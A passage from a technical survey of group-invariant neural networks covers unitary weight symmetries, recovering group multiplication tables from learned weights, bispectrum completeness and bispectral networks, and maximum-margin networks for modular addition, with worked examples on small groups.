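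With weights (1, ω*, ω), the signal (1, 2, 0) gives Wx = −1.73i, and its shifted copies (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1) give −1.5 + 0.87i and 1.5 + 0.87i. The squared absolute value is 3 each time. If the constant weights (1, 1, 1) are added to the neuron's weights, the squared absolute values become 12, 3 and 21, because the output now contains a cross term between the two frequencies that changes with the shift. A single neuron with mixed frequencies is therefore not invariant, and this argument doesn't need to compare scores, as the one about irreps competing for a limited norm does.

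Invariance does not determine the frequency, although one example in *Harmonics of Learning* misleadingly suggests that it does. For a logistic neuron invariant to the cyclic group with d elements, the paper gives only the frequency-1 weights, u e^(−2πig/d). Constant weights are also invariant, and Theorem 10 allows u e^(−2πikg/d) for any k from 0 to d − 1.

### Which networks have unitary symmetries

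Marchetti and colleagues prove the property for three kinds of model. The most natural is the spectral network, which multiplies the outputs of units together. The simplest spectral network outputs W(x)W(x)*, or |Wx|² for a neuron. Expanding this in x shows that the function determines every product W(g)W(h)*, and two sets of matrices with the same products differ by a unitary matrix, as required. Higher-order networks also have the property, including those built on the bispectrum, a third-order invariant that keeps phase relations.

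A single neuron σ(Wx) qualifies if, near 0, the activation σ equals σ(0) only at 0. The function then determines which small inputs have Wx = 0. Those inputs determine W up to a complex factor, which must be a phase if the norms are equal. A sigmoid of |z| and a leaky ReLU of |z| both meet this condition. An ordinary ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, fails it because every negative z gives the same output as 0.

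For a deep network, the result covers only the first layer and only commutative groups. The layer's units must have complex, orthonormal weight vectors, and the activation must be smooth, with a nonzero mixed second derivative ∂²σ/∂z∂z* at 0. Near zero input, the rest of the network must compute a constant plus a weighted sum of the units' activations, with coefficients aᵢ that are nonzero and all different. The second derivative of the network at zero input is then, up to a constant factor, a matrix with the units' weight vectors as eigenvectors and the aᵢ as eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues are distinct, this matrix determines the weight vectors up to phase.

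Marchetti and colleagues call the condition on the coefficients generic because almost any choice of aᵢ satisfies it, but exactly invariant networks are not generic and can violate it. One example is a network on Z3 with three neurons that each depend on one position of the signal, with activation |z|² and coefficients 1, 1, 1. Its output |x₀|² + |x₁|² + |x₂|² is invariant, yet no neuron's weights form a wave. Any other orthonormal set of weights, including the Fourier one, would compute the same function. With coefficients 1, 2 and 3, the network of one-position neurons is no longer invariant, but the Fourier network still is. The theorem's assumption therefore excludes networks that achieve invariance by treating several neurons alike.

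### Real weights

Almost all networks in practice have real weights, and Marchetti and colleagues list the real case as an open direction. We can work it out for Z3. A single invariant real neuron must have constant weights, because the only real phases are 1 and −1, and only 1 satisfies z³ = 1. In general, a real neuron can use only irreps whose values are all ±1. For a cyclic group of even order, these give constant and alternating weights, and for S3 they are the trivial and sign representations.

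Any other frequency requires a pair of neurons. Let u = (1, −0.5, −0.5) be a cosine and v = (0, 0.87, −0.87) a sine. On the signal (1, 2, 0) and its two shifts, the squared outputs of u are 0, 2.25 and 2.25, and those of v are 3, 0.75 and 0.75. Neither neuron is invariant, but the sum of their squared outputs is always 3. The sum is constant only because both squares have the same coefficient, so the real version of a Fourier feature violates the condition that all coefficients differ.

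If the pair is treated as a single two-dimensional unit, with rotations in place of phases, the unit fails the surjectivity premise because the rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees span only a two-dimensional space of matrices. A version of the theorem over the real numbers would need to weaken that premise.

For real ReLU networks, exact invariance does not lead to waves. *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (Agrawal and Ostrowski, 2022) classifies every network with one hidden ReLU layer that is invariant to a given finite group. Once redundant neurons have been merged, the group only permutes the neurons' weight vectors, sometimes flipping their signs. The basic building block is one vector w together with its translates, all with the same output weight. The choice of w is largely free. On Z3, for example, ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is a valid network, and each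 of its weight vectors has a single nonzero entry. The classification assumes nothing about the weights except that the whole network is invariant, so it shows that the complex theorem depends heavily on its other premises.

### Images, local filters and attention

An image can often be split into pieces that are signals on a group, even though the whole image is not. When quarter turns act on a 3 × 3 image, the four corners form one copy of the group and the four edge pixels form another. Marchetti and colleagues extend their result to such copies if the action is free, meaning that only the identity leaves any pixel in place. The centre pixel violates this condition because every turn fixes it, and they leave the general case open.

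The proof still holds for a single complex neuron. A quarter turn multiplies all nine weights by the same phase. At frequency 1, the corner weights are u, −iu, −u and iu, and the edge weights follow the same pattern with another constant. The weight at the centre must equal i times itself, so it is zero. More generally, a pixel's weight can be nonzero only if every group element that fixes the pixel has phase 1. This fits an experiment in *Bispectral Neural Networks* (Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues, 2022), which trained a network for invariance to rotation on patches of natural images. The network's filters resembled disk harmonics, which are waves around a circle multiplied by a radial profile. Disk harmonics with nonzero angular frequency are zero at the centre.

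The early layers of image networks more often contain Gabor filters, which are waves that fade with distance from a point. The theorem rules these out for a one-dimensional unit on a group, since all of the unit's weights have the same absolute value. Adding the outputs of shifted copies of one Gabor filter with equal coefficients can make an invariant network, but the coefficient condition again excludes this case. Marchetti and colleagues suspect that an extension to groupoids, in which composition is defined only locally, could cover local filters.

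They also leave open whether attention, the operation with which transformers combine information from different positions, has unitary symmetries. Later work suggests that attention in its usual form does not. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, study attention without the usual normalization. Multiplying the key weights by any invertible matrix and the query weights by its inverse transpose leaves the function unchanged. If the key is a single vector of length 2 and the query a single vector of length 1, halving the key and doubling the query preserves the total norm, but no unitary matrix relates the two settings.

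The theorem on a single attention layer constrains the weights of an invariant layer. Let A be the product of the key and query weights, and V the matrix of value weights. Apart from degenerate cases, the function the layer computes determines A and V up to multiplying one by λ and the other by 1/λ. Suppose the layer is invariant when the group permutes the coordinates of every token vector. Then each group element can change V at most by a sign, and A must commute with the group up to a sign. By Schur's lemma, a matrix that commutes with the group can act on every irrep at once, so exact invariance does not confine an attention layer to one irrep.

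### Reading the multiplication table from the weights

If the weights are the Fourier transform of a group, they determine the group's multiplication table. Let W(g) be the collection of all units' matrices at g, with the leftover matrices fixed so that W(e) is the identity in every unit. The product of g and h is then the element l for which W(l) is closest to W(g)W(h), multiplied unit by unit. On Z3, with the irreps in the order above, W(1) = (1, ω*, ω) and W(2) = (1, ω, ω*). Their entrywise product is (1, 1, 1) = W(0), so 1 + 2 = 0. This product is at distance √6 from both W(1) and W(2). In general, the distance is 0 for the correct element and √(2|G|) for every other element.

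For non-abelian groups, the rule multiplies elements in the wrong order. Since W(g) is the conjugate transpose of ρ(g), the product W(g)W(h) equals W(hg), not W(gh). On S3, for example, the rule returns (23) for (123) times (12), where the correct answer is (13). The resulting multiplication table is the transpose of the true one. Replacing every element by its inverse turns one table into the other, so the rule still identifies the group.

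The large gap between right and wrong candidates leaves room for error, which Theorem 17 of *Harmonics of Learning* quantifies. It uses the "unitarity defect" of a network. This is the largest distance that can remain between two weight settings of equal norm, after the best choice of unitary matrix for each unit, when their functions differ by at most δ. Let L be the largest entry of W*W − |G|I in absolute value, so that L = 0 for perfectly orthogonal weights. The recovered table is correct if L is at most |G|/2 and, for the change in the function that any translation causes, the defect stays below

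√(1/2 − L/|G|) / (√(|G| + L) + 1).

The proof shows that W(g)W(h) then lies within half the smallest distance between two candidates. With L = 0, the bound is 0.26 for a group with 3 elements, 0.20 for 6 and 0.06 for 113. The bound is strict. For example, a neuron on Z3 with output |Wx|² and weights of absolute value 1 can output as much as 3 on signals of length 1, but the theorem guarantees recovery only if a shift never changes that output by more than about 0.067.

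Sanborn and colleagues had introduced the method earlier and tested it on the three commutative groups with eight elements. For each group they trained a network on 100 random signals and all their translates, with labels that showed only which signals were translates of one another. The method recovered all three groups' multiplication tables exactly.

Marchetti and colleagues ran similar experiments on C6, the cyclic group with six elements, on C2 × C2 × C2, and on D3, the symmetry group of a triangle, which is isomorphic to S3. Their network received pairs of signals related by an unknown group element. The loss penalized any difference between the two outputs and any departure of the weights from unitarity. For all three groups, the recovered multiplication table matched the true one up to relabelling the elements. They then added Gaussian noise to one signal in each pair and trained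 20 networks at each noise level. Most runs still recovered the table up to a noise standard deviation of about 0.5, half that of the signal's entries. Beyond this, the success rate fell quickly to zero.

These results are somewhat weaker evidence of discovery than they look, because the network was given the dimensions of the group's irreps. The dimensions alone distinguish the only two groups of order six, since C6 has six irreps of dimension 1 and D3 has irreps of dimensions 1, 1 and 2. The dimensions are the same for all commutative groups of order eight, so there the table comes from the data. The noise experiments added noise to the training data, where much of it can average out, while the theorem's bound concerns how far the trained network is from invariance, so the experiments don't measure the bound.

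### Where the invariance comes from

The theorem describes any network that is exactly invariant and has the other properties, but it does not show that training produces such a network. In the experiments on table recovery, the loss directly rewarded invariance and unitarity, and the runs show that the optimizer reached weights close enough to the theorem's premises. Networks trained without such a loss may not reach such weights. According to *Open Problem* (Huh, 2026), standard networks trained on data augmented with transformed copies learn only approximate symmetries, not the exact weight-sharing pattern of the group.

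The gap also matters for group composition, where replacing a by ak and b by k⁻¹b leaves the answer ab unchanged. The theorem does not apply to the pair of input vectors u and v in Gromov's explicit weights for modular addition, because this replacement raises the phase of one input cosine and lowers the phase of the other by the same amount, which turns the neuron into a different neuron of the same frequency. The layer as a whole is invariant because its neurons exchange roles, which unitary symmetries do not allow. Explaining the composition networks therefore requires an argument based on the margin or on the dynamics of training.

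*Implicit Unitarity Bias in Tensor Factorization* (Huh and Jeong, 2025) starts from a multiplication table, without assuming that it belongs to a group, and analyzes a model called HyperCube. For a table with n symbols, HyperCube assigns an n × n complex matrix A_a to each row a, B_b to each column b and C_c to each possible entry c. It predicts whether c is the entry at (a, b) from the trace of A_a B_b C_c divided by n. Training fits the table while penalizing the squared sizes of the products A_a B_b, B_b C_c and C_c A_a, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to the weights.

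A fit is aligned if, wherever c is the correct entry, each of the three matrices is proportional to the conjugate transpose of the product of the other two. Huh and Jeong prove that when every symbol occurs once in each row and column of a table, an exact aligned fit exists only if relabelling the rows, columns and entries can turn the table into a group's table. The proof resembles the one for invariant networks. The table must be associative because matrix multiplication is associative and distinct symbols have distinct matrices. The best aligned fit uses the regular representation, with a penalty of 3n², or 108 for S3. Unitarity therefore follows from the objective and is not assumed. However, each matrix contains every irrep, so the theorem does not explain why a neuron would specialize in one.

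Huh and Jeong's proof that no unaligned fit does better relies on an additional condition, which their numerical experiments support. Huh describes the bound of 3n² as proved when the whole table is visible. It is an open question how many entries are enough to recover the rest; the proposed target is on the order of n log n randomly chosen entries out of n². *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* proves a different kind of recovery guarantee, for an algorithm that identifies an unknown symmetry among the subgroups of a finite group in polynomial time, for regression on a finite set of features. The algorithm uses only the data, not a network's weights.

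## The bispectrum and networks that learn it

A neuron with Fourier weights and output |Wx|² is invariant to shifts: it has the same output for a signal and its shifted copies. But it also has the same output for some signals that are not shifted copies of each other. An invariant is complete if two signals have the same value only when the group can turn one into the other. The bispectrum, which multiplies Fourier coefficients in threes, is complete for almost every signal. Sanborn and colleagues designed a network that learns the bispectrum from examples.

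### Invariants of a signal on a ring

Let x be a real signal on the integers modulo n. It is convenient here to drop the factor 1/n from the Fourier coefficients and write

x̂ₖ = Σ_g x(g) e^(−2πikg/n).

Shifting the signal by r places multiplies x̂ₖ by e^(−2πikr/n). This factor has absolute value 1, so the shift doesn't change the power spectrum, which is the list of squared sizes |x̂ₖ|². Changing the phases in any other way doesn't change the power spectrum either, but a shift can only change them in proportion to k. *A semidiscrete version of the Citti-Petitot-Sarti model as a plausible model* (2017) uses this to build pairs of signals that the power spectrum cannot distinguish.

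The triple correlation compares a signal with two shifted copies of itself:

T(s, t) = Σ_g x(g) x(g+s) x(g+t).

Shifting x only reorders this sum. The Fourier transform of T in both s and t is the bispectrum,

B(j, k) = x̂ⱼ x̂ₖ x̂ⱼ₊ₖ*,

with j + k taken modulo n. After a shift by r, the three factors contribute the phases −2πjr/n, −2πkr/n and +2π(j+k)r/n, which add up to zero. The bispectrum also contains the power spectrum, since B(0, k) = x̂₀|x̂ₖ|².

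Two signals on Z3 show the difference.

| Signal | x̂₀, x̂₁, x̂₂ | Power spectrum | T(0, 1) | B(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 3, −i√3, i√3 | 9, 3, 3 | 2 | 3i√3 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 3, i√3, −i√3 | 9, 3, 3 | 4 | −3i√3 |

The signal (1, 0, 2) is the mirror image of (1, 2, 0), not a shifted copy of it. Reversing a real signal replaces every Fourier coefficient with its complex conjugate, and so conjugates the bispectrum too. *The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors* (Kakarala, 2009) describes the same effect for a three-dimensional model of a hand and its reflection. The power-spectrum invariants of the two hands agreed to machine precision, while the bispectral entries that change sign under reflection differed by nearly 100%, the maximum possible under the measure used.

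### Recovering a signal from its bispectrum

The completeness theorem for cyclic groups assumes that none of the Fourier coefficients of x is zero. A real signal then has the same bispectrum as x exactly when it is a shifted copy of x. The proof is a procedure for recovering the signal, which Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues (2024), in *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion*, set out step by step:

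1. B(0, 0) = x̂₀³ gives x̂₀.
2. B(0, 1) = x̂₀|x̂₁|² gives the size of x̂₁. Its phase is unknown, so choose any phase for now.
3. B(1, 1) gives x̂₂, then B(1, 2) gives x̂₃, and so on, through x̂ₖ₊₁ = (B(1, k)/(x̂₁x̂ₖ))*.
4. With an arbitrary phase for x̂₁, the resulting signal usually has complex values. Exactly n phases make it real, and they correspond to the n shifts.

On Z3, the signal (1, 2, 0) has B(0, 0) = 27, B(0, 1) = 9 and B(1, 1) = 3i√3. The first two values give x̂₀ = 3 and |x̂₁| = √3. Since x is real, x̂₂ is the conjugate of x̂₁, so B(1, 1) = x̂₁³. The three cube roots of B(1, 1) have phases of 30, 150 and 270 degrees and are the values of x̂₁ for the shifts (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0), respectively.

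Step 3 divides by x̂₁ and x̂ₖ, so it fails if either is zero. The other coefficients can sometimes still determine the signal. On Z9, a real signal with x̂₁ = 0 is determined up to a shift if its other coefficients are nonzero, because products among the remaining frequencies fix their phases. This doesn't work on Z5. For example, 2 + cos(2πg/5) and 2 − sin(2πg/5) have the same bispectrum, because every product that depends on the phase of x̂₁ also contains x̂₂ or x̂₃, which are both zero. But the signals are not shifts of each other, because their waves differ in phase by 90 degrees and a shift on Z5 can only change the phase by multiples of 72 degrees. Without the constant 2, the whole bispectrum is zero, so it can't distinguish either wave from the zero signal.

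The margin and dynamics theorems predict that a neuron's weight vector will be such a wave. The bispectrum therefore describes generic data well but learned weights poorly.

Kakarala gives a weaker condition that allows some coefficients to vanish. On a cyclic group, the bispectrum still determines a signal up to a shift if the frequencies with nonzero coefficients include 0 and are closed under addition and negation. On Z6, for example, this covers a signal with frequencies 0, 2 and 4, which repeats every three places. Very small coefficients are also a problem, because dividing by them amplifies noise and each recovered coefficient is used to compute the next. Least-squares methods use more entries of the bispectrum for this reason.

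### Non-abelian groups

When the group is non-abelian, the Fourier coefficients are matrices, and tensor products of irreps take the place of the sum j + k. To form the tensor product A ⊗ B of two matrices, replace each entry of A by that entry times the whole matrix B. If ρ and σ are irreps, the matrices ρ(g) ⊗ σ(g) again form a representation, usually a reducible one. A unitary matrix C, the Clebsch–Gordan matrix, splits it into irreps ω₁, ω₂ and so on. With F(ρ) = |G|û[ρ], the bispectrum is

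B(ρ, σ) = [F(ρ) ⊗ F(σ)] C [F(ω₁)* ⊕ F(ω₂)* ⊕ …] C*,

where ⊕ arranges matrices as blocks along a diagonal. On a cyclic group every matrix is 1 × 1, the only ω is the irrep with frequency j + k, and the earlier formula returns.

Left translation by h multiplies each F(ρ) on the right by ρ(h)*. The first bracket therefore gains the factor ρ(h)* ⊗ σ(h)*, which equals C[ω₁(h)* ⊕ ω₂(h)* ⊕ …]C*. In the second bracket, each F(ω)* gains the factor ω(h) on its left, which cancels the ω(h)* from the first bracket.

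The tensor product of the two-dimensional irrep of S3 with itself is four-dimensional. Its character is the square of 2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, which is 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. This is the sum of the characters of all three irreps, so a single 4 × 4 bispectrum matrix combines all the Fourier coefficients of a signal on S3.

Kakarala shows that the bispectrum is complete on every compact group, including all finite groups and the group of 3D rotations, provided that all the Fourier matrices are invertible. This holds for almost every signal. The result dates from Kakarala's 1992 thesis, and the later paper gives a shorter proof by showing that the bispectrum equals an invariant that Smach and colleagues had proved complete. Their version computes a separate Fourier coefficient for each tensor product ρ ⊗ σ, which is redundant because that coefficient can be assembled from those of the irreps using C.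 Kondor's *The skew spectrum of functions on finite groups and their homogeneous spaces* (2007) builds the bispectrum directly from tensor products and points out that completeness makes higher-order spectra unnecessary.

### How many coefficients are enough

The full bispectrum has |G|² entries, far more than the |G| numbers in the signal. On a cyclic group of order n, the recovery procedure uses only n of them. Mataigne and colleagues extend this idea to other groups with their selective bispectrum. Their algorithm starts with the trivial irrep and one other, and adds a pair of irreps only if their tensor product contains an irrep not yet reached. On S3 it keeps three matrices, with 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries instead of 36.

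Mataigne and colleagues prove that the selected coefficients are complete for all finite commutative groups, for the dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons) and for two symmetry groups of the octahedron. For the 24 rotations of the octahedron, 4 of the 25 matrices suffice. The saving is smaller when measured in matrix entries, because a matrix for two irreps of dimension d has d⁴ of them. They count 172 entries, against 576 for the full bispectrum. The algorithm runs on any finite group, but completeness has not been proved for groups outside these families. Even for dihedral groups, the recovery procedure relies on a unitary matrix that is known to exist but is not easy to compute.

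Later work covers domains that are not groups. A rotation does not change a pixel's distance from the centre of an image, so an image on a disk is not a signal on the rotation group. Myers Lantow and Miolane, in *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (2025), expand the image in disk harmonics, with coefficients a(n, k) for angular frequency n and radial pattern k. A rotation by φ multiplies a(n, k) by e^(inφ). The products a(1, 1) a(n, 1) a(n+1, k)* link each angular frequency to the next, as in the recovery on a ring. Together with the products a(0, 1)² a(0, k)*, these products form a complete invariant if a(n, 1) is nonzero for every n. There are as many products as coefficients.

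The sphere is harder because its Fourier coefficients are vectors rather than invertible matrices. Kakarala proved a completeness theorem for spaces of this type, but its translations act on the opposite side from the sphere's rotations. Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues (2026) propose a reduced bispectrum for the sphere in *bispectrum*, a paper on a software library for seven group actions. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the highest frequency instead of its cube, and at a highest frequency of 16 there are 426 instead of 1,341. Their solver recovered every test signal at a highest frequency of 15, and they conjecture that the reduced bispectrum is complete for almost all signals.

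### Learning the Fourier matrix from data

The bispectral neural network of Sanborn and colleagues replaces the Fourier matrix with an n × n complex matrix W of trainable weights. If Wᵢ is row i, the outputs are

βᵢⱼ(x) = (Wᵢx)(Wⱼx)((Wᵢ ⊙ Wⱼ)*x),

where ⊙ multiplies two rows entry by entry and the star here means the complex conjugate. If the group is unknown, we don't know which row should have the frequency i + j. The third factor gets around this because the entrywise product of two one-dimensional irreps is again an irrep. If the rows of W are the irreps of a commutative group, the outputs are its bispectrum, up to scale. The trick doesn't work for irreps of higher dimension, and Mathe and colleagues still describe the learned version as limited to commutative groups.

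The network finally rescales its output vector to length 1, so it also ignores the overall strength of the signal. For a signal x, the training loss is

Σ_y ‖β(x) − β(y)‖² + γ‖x − W*Wx‖²,

where the sum runs over training signals y that are transformed copies of x. The first term alone would allow the network to give every signal the same output. The second prevents this by penalizing any information that the linear layer loses, with a weight γ. After each update, the training procedure also rescales every row of W to length 1.

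Sanborn and colleagues suspected that the Fourier solution is the only one for this kind of network. Marchetti and colleagues later proved that the weights must be irreps if the network is exactly invariant and meets their other conditions. Their theorem also covers networks that compute only the power spectrum, so it doesn't require completeness, which affects how much information about the signal the output retains.

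Sanborn and colleagues took 100 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from natural photographs. One dataset contained all 256 cyclic translations of each patch. The other contained a random 30% of the 360 whole-degree rotations, with each patch cropped to a disk. On translations, the rows of W converged to two-dimensional waves, which are the irreps of that group. On rotations, disk harmonics emerged. The evidence for both results is visual, since the paper shows the filters but doesn't measure how far they are from the irreps. As the input moved, the outputs of the linear layer traced sine curves while the final outputs stayed constant, even for handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. Recovering the exact multiplication tables of groups with eight elements is a stricter check, although it can succeed despite moderate errors in the weights.

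The patches had zero mean, so their coefficient for the trivial irrep was zero and the completeness theorem does not strictly apply to them. For translations of a 16 × 16 grid, however, the other products still determine the signal if all the other coefficients are nonzero.

### What completeness adds in practice

To test whether the trained network was complete, Sanborn and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's output matched its output for a chosen digit. For the network trained on rotations, every run ended at a rotated copy of that digit. They repeated the test on E2CNN, a classifier with rotation symmetry built in, and Augerino, which learns a range of transformations from a given family. For both, many runs ended at noise or unrelated images that had the same internal representation and predicted class as the digit.

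The comparison somewhat favours the bispectral network, because the test matched its output before any classifier. For the two classifiers, the test matched the last layer before the class probabilities, where a good classifier should already have discarded differences in handwriting. Although the bispectral network keeps all the information, with a small classifier added it was less accurate on rotated digits (98.1%) than E2CNN (99.3%) and Augerino (98.9%).

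Other networks use a fixed bispectrum as a pooling layer, which turns features that move with the input into invariant ones. Pooling layers usually take the maximum over the group, which stays the same under any rearrangement of the values. Mataigne and colleagues compared pooling layers on transformed images of digits and letters, in networks with similar numbers of parameters.

| Images and group | Filters | Maximum | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
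|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 8 rotations | 24 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits, 8 rotations and 8 reflections | 4 | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| Letters, 8 rotations | 24 | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| Letters, 8 rotations and 8 reflections | 20 | 71% | 74% | 79% |

The bispectrum has a large advantage over the maximum only when there are few filters. With two filters, accuracy on digits fell below 60% for the maximum but stayed above 85% for the selective bispectrum and the triple correlation, which are both complete invariants. With many filters, the maxima together retain enough information to tell the classes apart. The triple correlation does slightly better than the selective bispectrum even though both are complete, and Mataigne and colleagues suggest that its redundancy makes the information easier for later layers to use.

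Mathe and colleagues also found mixed results on medical images. Pooling with the selective bispectrum beat pooling with the maximum by 5.0 percentage points on three-dimensional organ scans, but only matched it on tissue slides.

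## Maximum-margin networks for modular addition

Once a network classifies every input correctly, its weights can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by growing indefinitely, so a theorem can only describe the direction in which they grow. Morwani and colleagues assume that training finds the direction with the largest margin. For addition modulo a prime p, they prove that each neuron in a network with this maximum margin has cosine weights that share a single frequency.

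### From training to the margin

Take a network with weights θ, an input x and its right answer y. The margin at this input is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one,

g(θ, x, y) = f(θ, x)[y] − max f(θ, x)[y′], with the maximum over all y′ ≠ y.

The margin h(θ) on a dataset is the smallest of these leads, so it is positive exactly when the network gets every answer right. A quadratic network is homogeneous of degree 3, so doubling all its weights multiplies every score, and so the margin, by 2³ = 8. Margins are therefore comparable only at equal norm, and the normalized margin is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1. Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm, which cubes the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights (u, v and w together), sums over neurons, and takes the cube root.

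At norm R, a quadratic network with normalized margin γ has a lead of at least R³γ on every input. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. Suppose two networks add modulo 5 with normalized margins of 0.030 and 0.015, and the four wrong answers always tie. At R = 10, the leads are 30 and 15, and the losses are about 4 × 10⁻¹³ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. At large norms, the loss therefore depends mainly on the normalized margin.

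Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this observation in *Regularization Matters*. They add a penalty λ‖θ‖^r to the cross-entropy, with any norm and any r > 0. If the network is homogeneous and can fit the data, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize this total tends to the largest possible value, γ*, as λ goes to zero.

We can prove this by contradiction. As λ shrinks, the minimum of the total goes to zero, because a large multiple of a maximum-margin network has almost no loss and a small λ makes its penalty negligible. The norm R of the minimizer must therefore grow without bound. If its normalized margin stayed below γ* by some fixed ε, we could replace it with a maximum-margin network of the same norm. The penalty would not change, but the loss would fall by a factor of roughly e^(εR³) for a network of degree 3, up to a constant that depends on the number of examples and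 classes. For large R the replacement would have a smaller total, which contradicts the choice of the minimizer.

The theorem concerns the global minimum, which gradient descent might not find. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent does find it for two-layer networks of infinite width, but only if each neuron's output is homogeneous of degree 2 in its weights. This excludes neurons with quadratic activations, which have degree 3.

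Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study training without a penalty. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss is cross-entropy or similar, and that at some point the loss is low enough to guarantee that all the training answers are right. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases under gradient flow. For an exponential loss on a network of degree 3, the smoothed margin is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖³. It approaches the true normalized margin as the loss goes to zero. The smoothed margin also never decreases under gradient descent if the steps are small enough and the activation is smooth, as the square is. The process is slow because the norm grows only like the cube root of the logarithm of the training time.

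Lyu and Li prove only that every limit of θ/‖θ‖ points towards a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of the problem of minimizing ½‖θ‖² while keeping a lead of at least 1 on every training example. Solving this problem is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin, because a larger normalized margin lets the network keep every lead at or above 1 with a smaller ‖θ‖. But a KKT point may not be an optimum, since it only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for one, the counterpart of zero slope for a function without constraints.

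In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) construct a dataset on which gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point of the max-margin problem that is not even a local optimum. They prove that for fully connected linear networks the KKT point is always a global optimum. They do not treat quadratic activations.

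Wei and colleagues describe the best weights but do not show that training finds them. Lyu and Li's theorem is about weights that training does find, but those may not be the best, and it uses the ordinary Euclidean norm of all the weights instead of the L2,3 norm. A theorem about maximum-margin networks therefore applies to trained networks only if training gets close to the global optimum, and for modular addition the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

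### Certifying a maximum

The margin h(θ) is a minimum over the data of a quantity that itself contains a maximum over wrong answers, so it is awkward to maximize directly. Morwani and colleagues use duality instead. The smallest margin on a dataset equals the smallest average margin under any distribution q over the data, so

γ* = max_θ min_q E_q[g(θ, x, y)], with θ ranging over networks of norm at most 1.

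To prove that a network θ* attains this maximum, it is enough to find a distribution q* that satisfies two conditions:

1. θ* has its smallest margin on every example to which q* gives weight.
2. No network of norm at most 1 has a larger average margin under q* than θ*.

For any network θ of norm at most 1, we then have

h(θ) ≤ average margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ* = h(θ*).

The first inequality holds because a minimum is never larger than an average, and the rest follows from the two conditions. The pair (θ*, q*) is a certificate because we can check the two conditions directly, even if we found the pair by guessing.

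With two classes, the average margin is a sum with one term per neuron, so condition 2 reduces to a search for the best single neuron. With more classes, the margin no longer splits this way, because the highest-scoring wrong answer depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues define a class-weighted margin, which replaces the highest wrong score with a weighted average of the wrong scores. This margin is again a sum over neurons, and it is never smaller than the true margin. If all the wrong answers with positive weight tie for the highest wrong score in θ*, the two margins of θ* are equal, and it is enough to check condition 2 for the class-weighted margin.

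Let ψ(ω) be the average class-weighted margin that a neuron ω contributes. The neuron's output is cubic in its weights, so ψ(ω) is ‖ω‖³ times its value when ω is rescaled to norm 1. If ψ* is the largest value at norm 1, the network's average margin is at most ψ* Σ‖ωᵢ‖³, which is at most ψ* when the L2,3 norm is at most 1. Any mixture of neurons that attain ψ* when rescaled reaches this bound, whatever their relative sizes, as long as the network's L2,3 norm is 1. The proof uses this freedom to balance the margins across the data, and it exists because the exponent 3 in the norm matches the degree of the network. Under the ordinary L2 norm, a single large neuron would have the highest average margin, but it could not solve the task.

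The certificate also constrains every other maximum-margin network. If a network has margin γ*, each inequality in the argument must be an equality, so all its neurons are best neurons, every example to which q* gives weight has the same margin, and all the wrong answers with positive weight tie.

### The theorem

Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues applies this method to addition modulo a prime p > 2, with training on all p² pairs. If the quadratic network has at least 4(p−1) neurons, its largest L2,3 margin is

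γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)).

In any network that reaches this margin, each neuron that is not zero has the form

u(a) = λ cos(2πζa/p + θ_u),

v(b) = λ cos(2πζb/p + θ_v),

w(c) = λ cos(2πζc/p + θ_w),

with one frequency ζ between 1 and (p−1)/2, one amplitude λ > 0, and phases that satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. Every one of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. Later work takes the result as the exact solution for quadratic activations; *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), for example, restates it in a study of arithmetic with label noise.

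The proof works for every odd modulus, not only for primes. It fails for an even modulus n because the alternating wave at frequency n/2 has a trilinear score of √n, compared with √(n/2) for the other frequencies. If all wrong answers count equally, only alternating neurons are optimal, and they cannot distinguish one even answer from another.

### The best neuron

For the certificate, let q* weight all p² pairs equally, and let the p−1 wrong answers also have equal weight. A neuron with centred w contributes 2T/(p(p−1)) to the average margin, where T is its trilinear score. We need to maximize T over u, v and w whose squared lengths sum to 1.

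When u, v and w each have length 1, the score is at most √(p/2), and only a neuron with a single frequency and phases that satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w reaches this bound. For lengths r, s and t, the bound is √(p/2) rst. If r² + s² + t² = 1, the product rst is largest when all three lengths are 1/√3, which gives a bound of √(p/2)/3^(3/2). Multiplying this bound by 2/(p(p−1)) gives γ*. A neuron with the maximum score has amplitude √(2/(3p)) in all three vectors.

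All frequencies are equally good at this stage. An average over pairs and wrong answers cannot explain why a network needs more than one frequency.

### The explicit network

The remaining step is to build a network of best neurons in which all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers tie. Write cos_ζ(x) for cos(2πζx/p), and sin_ζ(x) likewise. Then cos_ζ(a+b−c) is the sum of four products:

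- cos_ζ(a) cos_ζ(b) cos_ζ(c)
- −sin_ζ(a) sin_ζ(b) cos_ζ(c)
- sin_ζ(a) cos_ζ(b) sin_ζ(c)
- cos_ζ(a) sin_ζ(b) sin_ζ(c)

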